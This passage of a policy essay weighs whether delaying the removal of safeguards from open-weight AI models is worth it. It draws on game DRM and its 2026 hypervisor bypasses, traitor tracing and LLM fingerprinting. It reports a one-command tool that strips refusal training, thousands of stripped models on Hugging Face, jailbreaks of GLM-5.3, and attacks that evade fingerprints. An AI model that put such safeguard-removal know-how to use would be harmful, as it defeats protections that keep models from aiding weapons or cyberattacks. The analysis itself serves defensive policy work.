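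Anders Drachen, a researcher at Aalborg University, tracked the file-sharing network BitTorrent for three months in 2010 and 2011 and found about 12.6 million users pirating games. He concluded that earlier estimates of game piracy had been too high, PC Gamer reported. The most pirated game, *Fallout: New Vegas*, had 967,793 downloads. This doesn't contradict Volckmann, because Drachen counted downloads and did not estimate lost sales. Many people who download a game would never have bought it. If one in twenty of those *Fallout* downloaders would otherwise have paid, the publisher lost about 48,000 sales.

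### What paying customers put up with

The protection inconveniences customers. Denuvo limits how many computers can activate a game in a given period, and some games have to contact its servers from time to time. If those servers close, a game that still depends on them will stop working for people who bought it. Many players also complain that the constant checks make games stutter or run slowly, although Denuvo denies that its software affects performance.

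These complaints may also affect sales. A study at the Rotterdam School of Management (RSM) suggested that games with Denuvo get worse ratings than games without it, according to RSM's *Studie*. Volckmann studied only games with Denuvo, so his estimates of what it saves do not show how many people refused to buy a game because of it.

Copy protection also burdens the publisher, whose programmers have to build it in just when they are busiest finishing the game and can lose weeks of work on making it run fast. Denuvo also reportedly charges by the month or for each activation. Volckmann, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*, concluded that there was "little justification to employ Denuvo long-term (i.e. for more than three months)".

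Many publishers eventually remove Denuvo. *Doom Eternal* and *Devil May Cry 5* lost it on or around the day of release, while the publishers of *Monster Hunter: World* and *NieR: Automata* waited longer. KitGuru observes that most companies that remove it take about a year, much longer than Volckmann's results would justify.

### The bypasses of 2026

In December 2025 a group called MKDev demonstrated a new way to bypass Denuvo on *Persona 5 Royal*, and published an explanation of how it worked. The method uses a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system and normally allows one computer to run several operating systems at once. Software running above a hypervisor can get much of its information about the hardware only through the hypervisor. A pirate can therefore leave Denuvo's checks in the game and use a hypervisor to give them the answers they would get on a properly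 licensed machine, so that they pass.

This saved crackers most of the work on each game, because they no longer had to find and undo hundreds of checks. Once MKDev had done the work of the first break, others could adapt the method to new games very quickly. A pirated version of *Resident Evil Requiem* appeared within an hour of the game's release, and one of *Crimson Desert* was circulating on its first day. A group called DenuvOwO was soon publishing dozens of bypasses a day, according to TechSpot. By late April, crackers claimed to have bypassed every Denuvo game except those for virtual-reality headsets, according to PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow as crackers claim all non-VR games*. HotHardware described multiple reports that every single-player game outside virtual reality could now be "cracked or bypassed".

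To use a bypass, players had to give up much of their computer's security. They had to turn off Windows' hypervisor and other features that stop unapproved software from running at the deepest levels of the system. The first bypasses also required them to turn off Secure Boot, which checks that nobody has tampered with the software that starts the computer. They then had to install a program from anonymous pirates and give it complete control of the computer.

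Even if the pirates were honest, a mistake in their hypervisor could let someone else take over the computer almost without a trace. TweakTown's *Hypervisor-based bypasses defeat Denuvo with day-zero cracks* also warned of malware, slower performance and instability. The bypasses' makers told players to turn the security features back on after each session and supplied scripts for this, but Tom's Hardware expected that few would do so. Some well-known distributors of pirated games refused to carry the bypasses until they worked with Secure Boot on. One of them, FitGirl, labels these releases so that people know what they are downloading.

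A bypass is more trouble for each user than an ordinary crack, because each user has to change the computer's settings and accept the risk. Volckmann's data end in 2022, before the bypasses existed, so his 20% may overstate what a publisher loses when only a bypass is available. Some people who would have downloaded a crack will instead buy the game or wait for a crack.

### Denuvo's response, and where things stand

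At the end of March, Irdeto said it was working on stronger versions of Denuvo for the affected games. It promised that they would not slow the games down or run beneath Windows, as the bypasses do. The second promise limits what Irdeto can do. Kirigiri, who releases bypasses, argued that Denuvo will never be able to detect them properly because it runs as an ordinary program. The new versions may still have gained some time. According to TechSpot, DenuvOwO needed a few days to bypass the protection on the *Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection*, while other games had taken hours.

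Publishers also turned to periodic online checks. With a single activation, a ticket can keep working as long as the computer's fingerprint stays the same. If tickets expire, the game must regularly get a new one from the server, and a pirate using an old ticket has to find another way to keep playing. The company controls the server, so attackers can't take it apart as they can the game. But honest customers then need an internet connection for a game they play alone, and depend on the server for longer.

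Meanwhile, ordinary cracks were getting faster. Voices38's first complete removal of Denuvo from a 2026 game took just over a month, according to Outlook Respawn. *Pragmata* also took about a month, and *LEGO Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* was cracked almost as soon as it went on sale, as InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) reported. In early September, crackers broke six games in one day. Voices38 cracked five, and 0xZeOn, who had returned after a break, cracked the sixth. Many of the games were years old, so their publishers probably lost little, but the pace suggested that voices38 had much better tools than before. Unlike the bypasses, these cracks work with Windows' security features switched on. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* gives this as a reason for their popularity.

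The piracy group DenuvOwO disbanded in late September after Denuvo sued voices38, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026). But cracks continued to appear, as Tagliaferri reported in *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti* (2026), and the bypass method is public, so other groups can use it. Between 2020 and 2025, Denuvo usually protected a new game through its first weeks, but as of December 2026 publishers cannot count on it to do so.

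### Why a few weeks were worth paying for

For a game that would earn $100 million if nobody could pirate it, Volckmann's estimates imply that an immediate crack costs the publisher $20 million and a crack after six weeks costs $5 million. Delaying the crack by six weeks is therefore worth $15 million. Another six weeks of delay is worth $5 million more, and any further delay is worth almost nothing.

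The publisher doesn't need to be confident that the lock will hold. Suppose that Denuvo's fees, the extra programming and the lost goodwill cost $3 million, and that the lock either fails at once or lasts twelve weeks. The publisher breaks even if the chance of lasting is

$3 million ÷ $20 million = 15%.

So copy protection can be worth buying even if it fails four times in five. The one-break view is still right about what happens after a crack, but by the time most cracks appeared, few potential full-price buyers were left.

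Delay was also valuable because each new game brought a new wave of sales, and Denuvo could change its protection for that game if necessary. A crack for last year's game didn't let anyone play this year's. The hypervisor bypass did so much damage because it worked on new releases too. Irdeto can still try to block it in future games, and if it succeeds, the copies that pirates already have will do little harm to those games' sales.

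## Whether delay helps when harm is spread over years

Game publishers benefit from a short delay because most full-price buyers pay in the first weeks, and owners of safes benefit because a guard is on the way. Neither reason applies directly to an open-weight model, which people can misuse for as long as it remains useful to them, perhaps for years. The value of a delay depends on when the harm would have happened and what others do in the meantime.

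### How much harm a delay avoids

The harm that remains after a delay is

*H*(*D*) = ∫<sub>*D*</sub><sup>*T*</sup> *h*(*t*) *v*(*t*) d*t*

Here *t* is the time since the developer released the model, and *D* is the delay, the time until attackers can misuse the model despite its safeguards. *T* is the time when counting stops, for example because the model has become too old to be worth misusing. The rate of attempted harm, *h*(*t*), is the damage per week that attackers would do if nothing else stopped them. Society's remaining vulnerability, *v*(*t*), is the share of that damage that nobody prevents, from 0 if every attempt fails to 1 if every attempt succeeds. The integral adds up *h* × *v* from *D* to *T*.

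Suppose first that *v* stays constant and that the harm is a game publisher's losses to piracy. If the losses decline exponentially and 90% of them fall in the first 12 weeks, 10% remain after 12 weeks. After six weeks, half that time, the square root of 10% remains, or about 32%. A six-week delay therefore prevents about 68% of the losses, close to the three-quarters that Volckmann's estimates imply.

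Suppose *v* is still constant but the harm is spread evenly over five years, or 260 weeks. The same six-week delay prevents 6 ÷ 260, or about 2%, of the harm. To prevent 68%, the safeguard would have to last almost three and a half years.

Even 2% may be too high. The formula assumes that an attack prevented in the first six weeks never happens. This is reasonable for games, because someone who has bought a game no longer needs a pirated copy. But a group planning a biological attack can wait six weeks and then carry it out. If all attackers are this patient, the delay postpones the harm but prevents almost none of it, unless *v* has fallen by then.

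### What changes when defences improve

Suppose the harm is again spread evenly over five years, but there is a defence that takes one year to build and then stops 90% of attacks. The table below shows the effect of a one-year delay, with harm measured in years of unhindered attacks.

| What defenders do | Harm without the delay | Harm with the delay | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 4 | 20% |
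| Start building on the day of release | 1 + (4 × 0.1) = 1.4 | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 71% |
| Start building after the first attacks | 1 + (4 × 0.1) = 1.4 | 1 + (3 × 0.1) = 1.3 | 7% |

The delay prevents about ten times as much harm if defenders start at once as it does if they wait for the first attacks. Most of the reduction in harm from 5 to 0.4 still comes from the defence, which alone would bring it down to 1.4. Once the defence is ready, each further year of delay reduces the harm by only another 0.1.

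Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, made the case for using such a period in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She pointed out that the best models keep getting more expensive to train, while the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly. A government can track the few most advanced developers by looking for enormous computing clusters, but to stop everyone from getting a model that can help a beginner make smallpox, it has to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller computers. Toner compared this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land was a suspect.

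She therefore proposed the idea of an "adaptation buffer", the time between when a dangerous ability first appears in a model and when it spreads. Defenders can use this time to prepare, because they know what criminals will soon be able to do. Her examples include training the operators of power grids and water systems, checking orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She offered these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. The buffer lengthens if developers wait before releasing equivalent open models, or if researchers forecast a dangerous ability earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps people with laboratory tasks.

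Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues sorted preparations into three kinds in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). Avoidance makes people less likely to attempt the harm, by threatening punishment or restricting materials, so it lowers *h*. Defence makes attempts fail, and remedy limits the damage from those that succeed, so both lower *v*. If criminals use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff, the company can hide staff contact details (avoidance), train staff to recognise the emails (defence) and put misleading documents on its servers in case someone breaks in (remedy). Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out while checking whether they work. They recommend releasing models in stages to give society time for this.

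### The lead of closed models

Supporters of open-weight releases can point out that some of this time would exist without tamper resistance, because the most capable models are closed and open-weight models match them only some months later. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this gap "preparation time" for people who protect computer systems.

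Recent estimates mostly put open-weight models two to eight months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time between the first public availability of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model with the same overall score. The gap was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model at the start of December 2026, and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo. *Open-weight models*, from the AI research group Epoch AI, gives an average of four months for January to May 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

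AISI found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, and the seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found a gap near the top of AISI's range.

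Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind when the questions were public and eight to ten months behind when they were private, probably because developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or by accident. The real gap may be longer than these figures, because companies often have stronger models than those they have released. But as the blogger Zvi observed in *On Kimi K3*, AI now advances more in a month than it used to, so defenders may have more to prepare for in the same time.

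A lead of a few months is shorter than many defences would need. If closed models were four months ahead of open-weight ones, defenders who needed a year would be exposed for eight months after the open-weight model came out. A safeguard that held for those eight months would protect them until they were ready. If the defenders needed only three months, they would be ready before the release, and the safeguard would add little.

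### What defenders did with one head start

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could find flaws in software and build working attacks on them without human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, about 50 at first, so that they could repair important software before criminals had a similar model. This restricted release was an adaptation buffer in practice. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the early results.

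Within about a month the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. Repairs were much slower for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to these projects and knew of only 75 that had been fixed. It was still early in the 90 days that Anthropic gives maintainers before publishing a flaw, and some may have fixed flaws without announcing it. But some maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

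Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of every severity by that date and knew of 97 repairs, or 6%, according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives 629 repairs for 5,087 reported flaws in November, or 12%. These counts are uncertain, because Anthropic marked only 217 flaws as fixed in a separate list on 2 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the small number of repairs suspicious and complained that Anthropic would not release the details.

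Meanwhile, the head start was running out. Z.ai announced its open-weight model GLM-5.3 on 14 August but, KrASIA reported, delayed the public release by about two weeks for more security checks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that this model could also build complete attacks by itself. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but researchers at Epoch AI also found GLM-5.3 capable of carrying out attacks well.

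That experiment used Firefox's security fixes. Mozilla publishes the code of a fix before the updated browser reaches its users, so an attacker can study the code to find the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to turn such fixes into attacks. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. This cost about $1,000 per version, after the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on setup and testing. The result was a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed.

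Defenders can therefore increase *v* for a few days while trying to reduce it. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, which shortens this period but may not be fast enough. Anthropic will also give maintainers less time, publishing serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the change takes effect in 2027 and was made because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw.

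The head start clearly helped organisations that could repair their own code quickly. It was too short for the volunteers, and a few more weeks would not have been enough.

### Late harm, slow defences and unprotected rivals

Delaying the removal of a model's safeguards does not prevent harm that would come after the delay anyway. A group that wants to make a biological weapon needs a laboratory, materials and practice as well as advice, so the attack may come years after the model's release. The group may also form after the release, and if its members first download the model in the third year, it makes no difference to them whether the safeguards lasted one day or one year.

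Defences can also take much longer than the delay. Bernardi and colleagues mention that society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the objection that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. If the defence in the earlier table took four years to build instead of one, a one-year delay would prevent only about 24% of the harm, little more than with no defence at all. Toner also worries that the buffer may turn out too short or the preparations too difficult, and that new techniques could suddenly make models that people already have much more dangerous.

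Governments may not start preparing until something has gone wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that the public resists preparing for a disaster but reacts strongly after the first small one. On this view, early misuse will provoke a response before anyone can do much worse. The last row of the table describes this case, where a delay hardly helps because the defenders start later too. The essay acknowledges that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning. A ban after an attack would also not stop people using the copies they already have.

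The most immediate problem is that attackers can choose another model. If a comparable model without effective safeguards appears after a time *S*, the first model's safeguards make no difference from then on. The harm they avoid is

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>min(*D*, *S*)</sup> *h*(*t*) *v*(*t*) d*t*

where min(*D*, *S*) is whichever of the two times is shorter. Ergo shows how short *S* can be. Its weights came out four weeks after those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had a higher overall score in Raschka's comparison. Unless Kimi's safeguards were hard to remove, or Ergo was better at some particular dangerous task, even a perfect safeguard in Ergo would have delayed nobody. A developer's safeguards matter most when its model is the best that anyone can download, and in 2026 a leading open-weight model often had a rival within months.

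### Attacks that get cheaper every year

Safeguards that rely on making an attack expensive also weaken with time, because the computing that an attacker needs gets cheaper. If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, a barrier that should still cost an attacker *B* dollars after *n* years has to cost

*B* × *r*<sup>*n*</sup>

dollars today. To remain at $10,000 after three years, the barrier must cost about $740,000 today if attacks become 4.2 times cheaper each year (10,000 × 4.2³), or about $27,000 if they become 1.4 times cheaper. At these rates, the attack on the filtered models that costs roughly $200 today would cost about $3 or about $73 in three years.

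The slower rate, 1.4 times a year, is Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the computing power that a dollar buys has grown. The faster rate, 4.2 times a year, multiplies this by Epoch AI's estimate that better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year. An example from Bernardi and colleagues falls between the two. Training the language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

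Neither rate reliably forecasts attacks on safeguards. Better training methods tend to arrive in jumps, so an average over past years may be a poor guide to the next three. The threefold estimate is also about training a new model, whereas the attacker always starts from the same old one. The slower rate is therefore a better guide to changes in the cost of repeating a known attack, and the faster one to changes in the cost of training a replacement. But someone may discover a much better attack, which would immediately make both rates irrelevant. Neither rate includes the attacker's working hours.

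The rates are more useful for finding an upper limit on the delay. Even a perfect safeguard on one of the small filtered models could add no more than about $360,000 to an attacker's costs, because the attacker could train a similar model for that much. The cost of training one would stay above $10,000 for about two and a half years at the faster rate and more than ten years at the slower one. Two and a half years might be enough to repair a lot of software, but probably not to change how a country's hospitals manage their computers.

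### When delay alone is worth paying for

Even if defences do not improve in the meantime, a delay is worth paying for if much of the harm would come early, attackers would not simply wait, no unprotected rival is available, and the safeguard costs less than the harm it prevents. Suppose that misuse of a model would do $50 million of damage, and that a safeguard lasting six weeks costs $3 million in engineering and lost performance. If 90% of the damage would come in the first 12 weeks, the safeguard prevents about $34 million of it. If the damage would be spread evenly over five years, the safeguard prevents only about $1.2 million, which is less than it costs.

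Some misuse may come early. For example, criminals might rush to use a new model against software flaws that their victims will repair within weeks. But there is no obvious reason why much of the harm that worries people most, such as a biological attack, would come in the first months. For such harm, a delay is worthwhile only as part of a plan in which particular people are building a particular defence and expect to finish it before the safeguard fails.

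Developers can also gain time by publishing the weights later. Outsiders can't shorten this delay unless they steal the weights, and defenders know when it will end, whereas an attacker who removes a safeguard in private has no reason to announce it. However, honest users have to wait too. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed, so the wait would depend on how ready society is rather than last a fixed number of weeks.

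Better data could settle much of this. Investigators could record which model a criminal used, when its developer released it and when the criminal obtained it, which would show whether misuse comes early or late. Each month, software companies could publish the share of their customers' machines that still have a known flaw, which would help measure how fast *v* is falling. Testers could measure how long it takes after a protected model's release for an unprotected model to match it at the dangerous task itself, since models with similar overall scores can differ greatly on that task. They could also attack the same protected model every year, using current tools at current prices, and publish what it cost.

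## One break for every copy, and attempts to make copies differ

The difficulty of an attack matters much less if only one attacker has to do the work. Sellers of films, software and pay television have faced this problem for decades, and many of them tried individualization. This means making each copy different, so that an attack on one does not work on the others or the seller can trace a leaked copy to its source.

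### The darknet argument

In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and colleagues at Microsoft used "darknet" to mean every way people share copies, from handing tapes to friends to file-sharing networks. They assumed that some users will always be able to get a widely sold work in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if they can and want to, and that fast connections link those people. If all three assumptions are true, a lock has to stop every buyer, because the first one who gets past it can supply the rest.

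The argument depends on how easily copies spread. Biddle and colleagues thought that if everyone could get a copy instantly, even sophisticated locks would be useless. But if people shared only within small, isolated groups, a weak lock would be highly effective, because every group would need its own expert to break it. In 2002 they expected courts to keep closing down networks with a central index, as had happened to Napster. They also found that a small fraction of computers supplied most of the files on supposedly decentralised networks, which gave lawyers obvious targets. They still expected copying to continue, because groups of friends overlap and popular works would pass from one group to the next.

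After a break, people can share either a tool for repeating the attack, such as the DVD-unlocking program DeCSS, or the unlocked product itself, such as a copied film. Biddle and colleagues call a system weak against "break once, break everywhere" if what an attacker learns from one player works on all the others. A system with a shared master key has this weakness. Smart cards with separate keys and safes with randomly placed relockers resist it much better. But even if every DVD player had needed a different attack, a film copied from one of them would have played on any computer.

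### Making every program different

Software companies normally sell millions of identical copies of a program, so an attack that works on one works on all. Fred Cohen's *Operating System Protection Through Program Evolution* (1993) proposed making the copies differ. A tool can replace an instruction with an equivalent one, for example by adding a number to itself instead of doubling it. It can also reorder instructions when the order doesn't matter, insert useless instructions, or move blocks of code and connect them with jumps. The program still does the same work, but an attack that relies on finding a particular instruction in a particular place will fail.

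*SoK: Automated Software Diversity* (2014), a survey by Larsen, Homescu and colleagues, describes ways to vary a program at every level. Developers can vary individual instructions, the order of functions, the arrangement of data and the place in memory where the program runs. Researchers have judged these methods by counting the possible versions, checking how many code fragments useful to an attacker stay in the same place, and running real attacks.

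A large number of versions can give a false sense of security. Most operating systems now load programs at random places in memory. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (2004), Shacham, Page and colleagues attacked a web server with this protection on a 32-bit computer, where the code they needed could be in any of 65,536 positions. The server recovered after each wrong guess without changing position, so they kept guessing and broke in after 216 seconds on average. Newer 64-bit computers have far more possible positions.

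This kind of variation is most useful against an outsider who wants to break into many people's computers. It helps less against piracy, because a pirate needs only one working copy to share. In *Software Piracy Prevention through Diversity* (2004), Anckaert, De Sutter and De Bosschere proposed making every installed copy unique and tailoring each update to a single copy. A pirated copy would still run, but the seller could refuse to supply its updates, and without them it would become outdated. The scheme wouldn't protect a downloaded AI model, because it works only for software that customers need to keep updating.

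A developer could also vary a model's weights between copies. In many layers, the developer can shuffle the order of the internal units, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. This would defeat a tool that altered particular weights at fixed positions, but people can remove safeguards without such a tool, because fine-tuning works regardless of how the units are ordered. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, describes a free program released in late 2025 that removes refusal training with a single command. One person used it on 72 families of models in 79 days. If the same tool works on models from different companies, shuffling the copies of one model is unlikely to stop it.

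### Tracing traitors and revoking keys

When a seller can't prevent copying, it can try to find out who was responsible. *Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994) gives a way to do this for pay television. The "traitors" are subscribers who combine the keys from their decoders to build a pirate decoder.

In a simplified version, the broadcaster splits the key to a programme into 100 parts, all of which a decoder needs. It encrypts each part separately under 20 different keys, and gives each subscriber one of those 20 keys at random for each part. A pirate decoder has to contain at least 100 keys, one for each part. If three traitors built it together, at least one of them must have supplied 34 or more. An innocent subscriber would share about five of the pirate's keys by chance. The broadcaster can buy the pirate decoder, compare its keys with its records, and confidently accuse anyone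 with 34 or more matches. The scheme makes the broadcast longer, because it has to include 2,000 encrypted parts.

Tracing identifies a culprit but doesn't disable the pirate decoder. To disable it, the seller needs to revoke keys. The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which film studios and electronics companies developed for HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, does this with a tree of keys.

Suppose there are only eight players, numbered 1 to 8. Each holds four keys: one shared by all eight, one shared by its group of four (1–4 or 5–8), one shared by its pair (1–2, 3–4, 5–6 or 7–8), and one of its own. The studio encrypts the film with a disc key and normally puts one copy of that key on the disc, encrypted so that any player can decrypt it with the key they all share.

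Now suppose that someone publishes the four keys from player 3. On new discs, the studio stops using those four and encrypts the disc key three times instead, once each with

- the key for players 5–8
- the key for players 1 and 2
- player 4's own key.

Each of the other seven players can open one of these, but player 3 can't open any. With a billion players, cutting off one takes about 30 encrypted copies of the disc key, which take up very little space. AACS uses a more efficient tree, which never needs more than 2*r* − 1 copies to cut off *r* players.

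AACS did not keep films locked for long. In December 2006 a hobbyist showed how to copy HD DVDs using keys that a software player had left in a computer's memory. In February 2007 another hobbyist found a key that worked on every disc released by then, much like the key that all eight players share in the example. The organisation that runs AACS revoked the affected software players, so their owners had to install an update to play new discs. The first discs with the new keys went on sale in late May, but people had reportedly extracted the replacement key from an advance copy about a week earlier.

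Revocation also protected only discs the studio had yet to sell, not older discs or films that people had already copied. For an open-weight model, the nearest equivalent is to refuse a misbehaving customer the next version. This may be a serious punishment for a company, but it doesn't affect the copy the company already has.

### Fingerprints inside a model

Developers can adapt tracing more easily than revocation. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), short for "open-access, monetizable and loyal", proposes one way to adapt it. Ideally, people could run an OML model on their own computers but would need the owner's permission for every use. Cheng and colleagues proved that no design can guarantee this against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted queries. The version they consider practical today lets people use the model first and checks for cheating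 afterwards.

Companies that want to offer the model to customers sign a licence, put down a deposit and promise to report every use. Before handing over the model, the owner trains it to give particular answers to a set of secret questions. These pairs of questions and answers are its fingerprints. Inspectors then pose as customers and ask some of the secret questions. If the company's service gives the secret answer but the company hasn't reported the query, it loses its deposit. When a company hides a share *a* of its queries, the chance of catching it with *n* questions is

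1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

For a company that hides one query in ten, 50 questions give a 99.5% chance.

A secret answer has to be unusual enough to identify the model but natural enough that learning it doesn't damage the model. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues chose words that were sensible but slightly less likely than the model's usual choices. They fitted 24,576 fingerprints into a model with 8 billion parameters with little loss of performance, while earlier methods had managed a few hundred at most. More than 60% of fingerprints survived when they inserted 8,192 and then fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions.

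This can be strong evidence. In their experiments the owner secretly picks each answer from three candidates, so an unrelated model should give the right one no more than a third of the time. By their formula, the chance of an unrelated model getting at least 60 out of 100 right is less than one in a million. If the owner gives every recipient a model with different fingerprints, the owner can also tell from the answers whose copy it was, but not whether that recipient leaked it or a thief stole it. Each test uses up fingerprints, because the company under suspicion sees the questions and can block them later, so an owner needs a large supply.

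An inspector also has to be able to query the model. In a talk on *OML*, Cheng (2025) acknowledged that the method misses private use and that checking only afterwards may increase safety risks. Evidence that arrives a month late can still be worth money to a company that has lost licence fees, but it comes too late if the model has helped someone make a weapon.

### Comparing and merging copies

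Giving each copy its own fingerprint creates a weakness, because people with different copies can compare them. Biddle and colleagues warned that averaging several copies of a song or film badly damages the fingerprints. Two companies with different copies of a language model can send each customer's question to both copies and refuse to answer when the copies disagree. This hides all the fingerprints if none appears in more than one copy.

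Nasery and colleagues responded by giving each fingerprint to a random selection of copies, which is close to what Chor, Fiat and Naor did with keys. In one experiment they simulated 2,048 copies, each with a 24.3% chance of receiving any given fingerprint. With 2,048 fingerprints, a copy gets about 500 of them, and any three copies have about 29 in common. If three companies collude and compare their copies, they will see no disagreement on those 29, so their shared service will give the secret answers. The owner then checks which companies had all 29. The three colluders did, while an innocent company would typically have about seven. In the experiment, the owner could identify at least one of the three almost every time once there were more than 2,048 fingerprints.

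Larger groups are much harder to catch. The number of fingerprints that guarantees detection of a group of *K* cheats grows in proportion to

2<sup>*K*</sup> × *K*<sup>*K* + 1</sup>,

which is about 770 times as large for five cheats as for three. Nasery and colleagues doubt that large groups will form, because running five models for every question costs five times as much as running one. But the cheats could instead merge their copies into a single model, for example by averaging the weights, and pay only once. Cheng lists this among the attacks that can weaken or remove fingerprints. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) cites recent studies in which merged copies of image generators became harder to identify but still produced high-quality pictures.

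A determined attacker may not need partners. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten recent fingerprinting methods, including the one with 24,576 fingerprints. They evaded every fingerprint for eight of the methods, and 94% and 65% for the other two, while the models stayed useful. This is a serious result, especially since several of the researchers had worked on the fingerprints. It also suggests that surviving ordinary fine-tuning is a poor test of whether a fingerprint can survive an attack. *EverTracer* (2025) describes a newer method that its developers tested against merging and against pruning, which removes some of a model's weights. They call these tests limited and note that researchers have yet to systematically study deliberate attempts to erase this kind of fingerprint.

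People can also damage a mark without trying to hide anything. Many hobbyists compress models to fit on home computers or merge them to combine their strengths. Casper and colleagues report that marks meant to identify a model's output can become undetectable after either change.

### How stripped models spread

Even perfect fingerprints would not stop people from sharing a model whose safeguards someone has already removed. Casper's search of Hugging Face in November 2025 found about 7,000 such models. By early March 2026, 10a Labs had found 12,182 by searching for more terms, in several languages, and using an AI model to sort the results. These were 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed versions of them and 547 merged models. Hugging Face had 2,669,509 public models at the end of February, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026), so about one in 220 was a model with its safeguards removed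 or a copy of one.

The increase from 7,000 to 12,182 doesn't measure growth, because the methods differed. Nobody checked the AI model's sorting by hand. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) had earlier counted 11,598, but it included models that never had safeguards. The data from 10a Labs provides better evidence of growth. People published about 89 newly stripped originals a month before the one-command tool came out, and about 338 a month afterwards.

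Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed versions, much as a small fraction of computers supplied most of the files on the networks that Biddle and colleagues described. Hugging Face could therefore make stripped models harder to find by closing a few accounts. One of the three, with 936 compressed versions, disappeared from the site after 10a Labs had collected its data. But 10a Labs found that copies survive under other accounts and on other sites, and Lin and colleagues found a third of the models they studied on some or all of five other platforms.

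Varying the copies of a model therefore does little to limit this kind of sharing. Suppose a developer gave a million people a million different copies, and each copy needed a new attack costing $10,000. If one person paid the $10,000 and published the result, the other 999,999 could download it for free. The same would happen if the developer had filtered the training data and somebody taught the model the missing biology. A fingerprint might show whose copy was published, but if that person downloaded it anonymously, the fingerprint may lead only to a throwaway email address. One person could also download several copies under different names and compare them without accomplices.

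### The remaining obstacles

Even when downloads are free, most people, including some with bad intentions, seem to use whatever is easy to install. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended stripped models, and classed a quarter of them as openly malicious. In their instructions, 43% mentioned a service that installs a model with one command, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. New applications increased when that service matured, several months before the surge in stripped models.

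A model's size is also an obstacle, though more to running it than to downloading it. About 41% of the models and other files in the 10a Labs collection had 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. A compact copy of Amazon's Ergo would take about 13 hours to download on a 100-megabit connection, but it would be harder to find eight powerful processors to run it, or someone willing to rent them out without asking questions.

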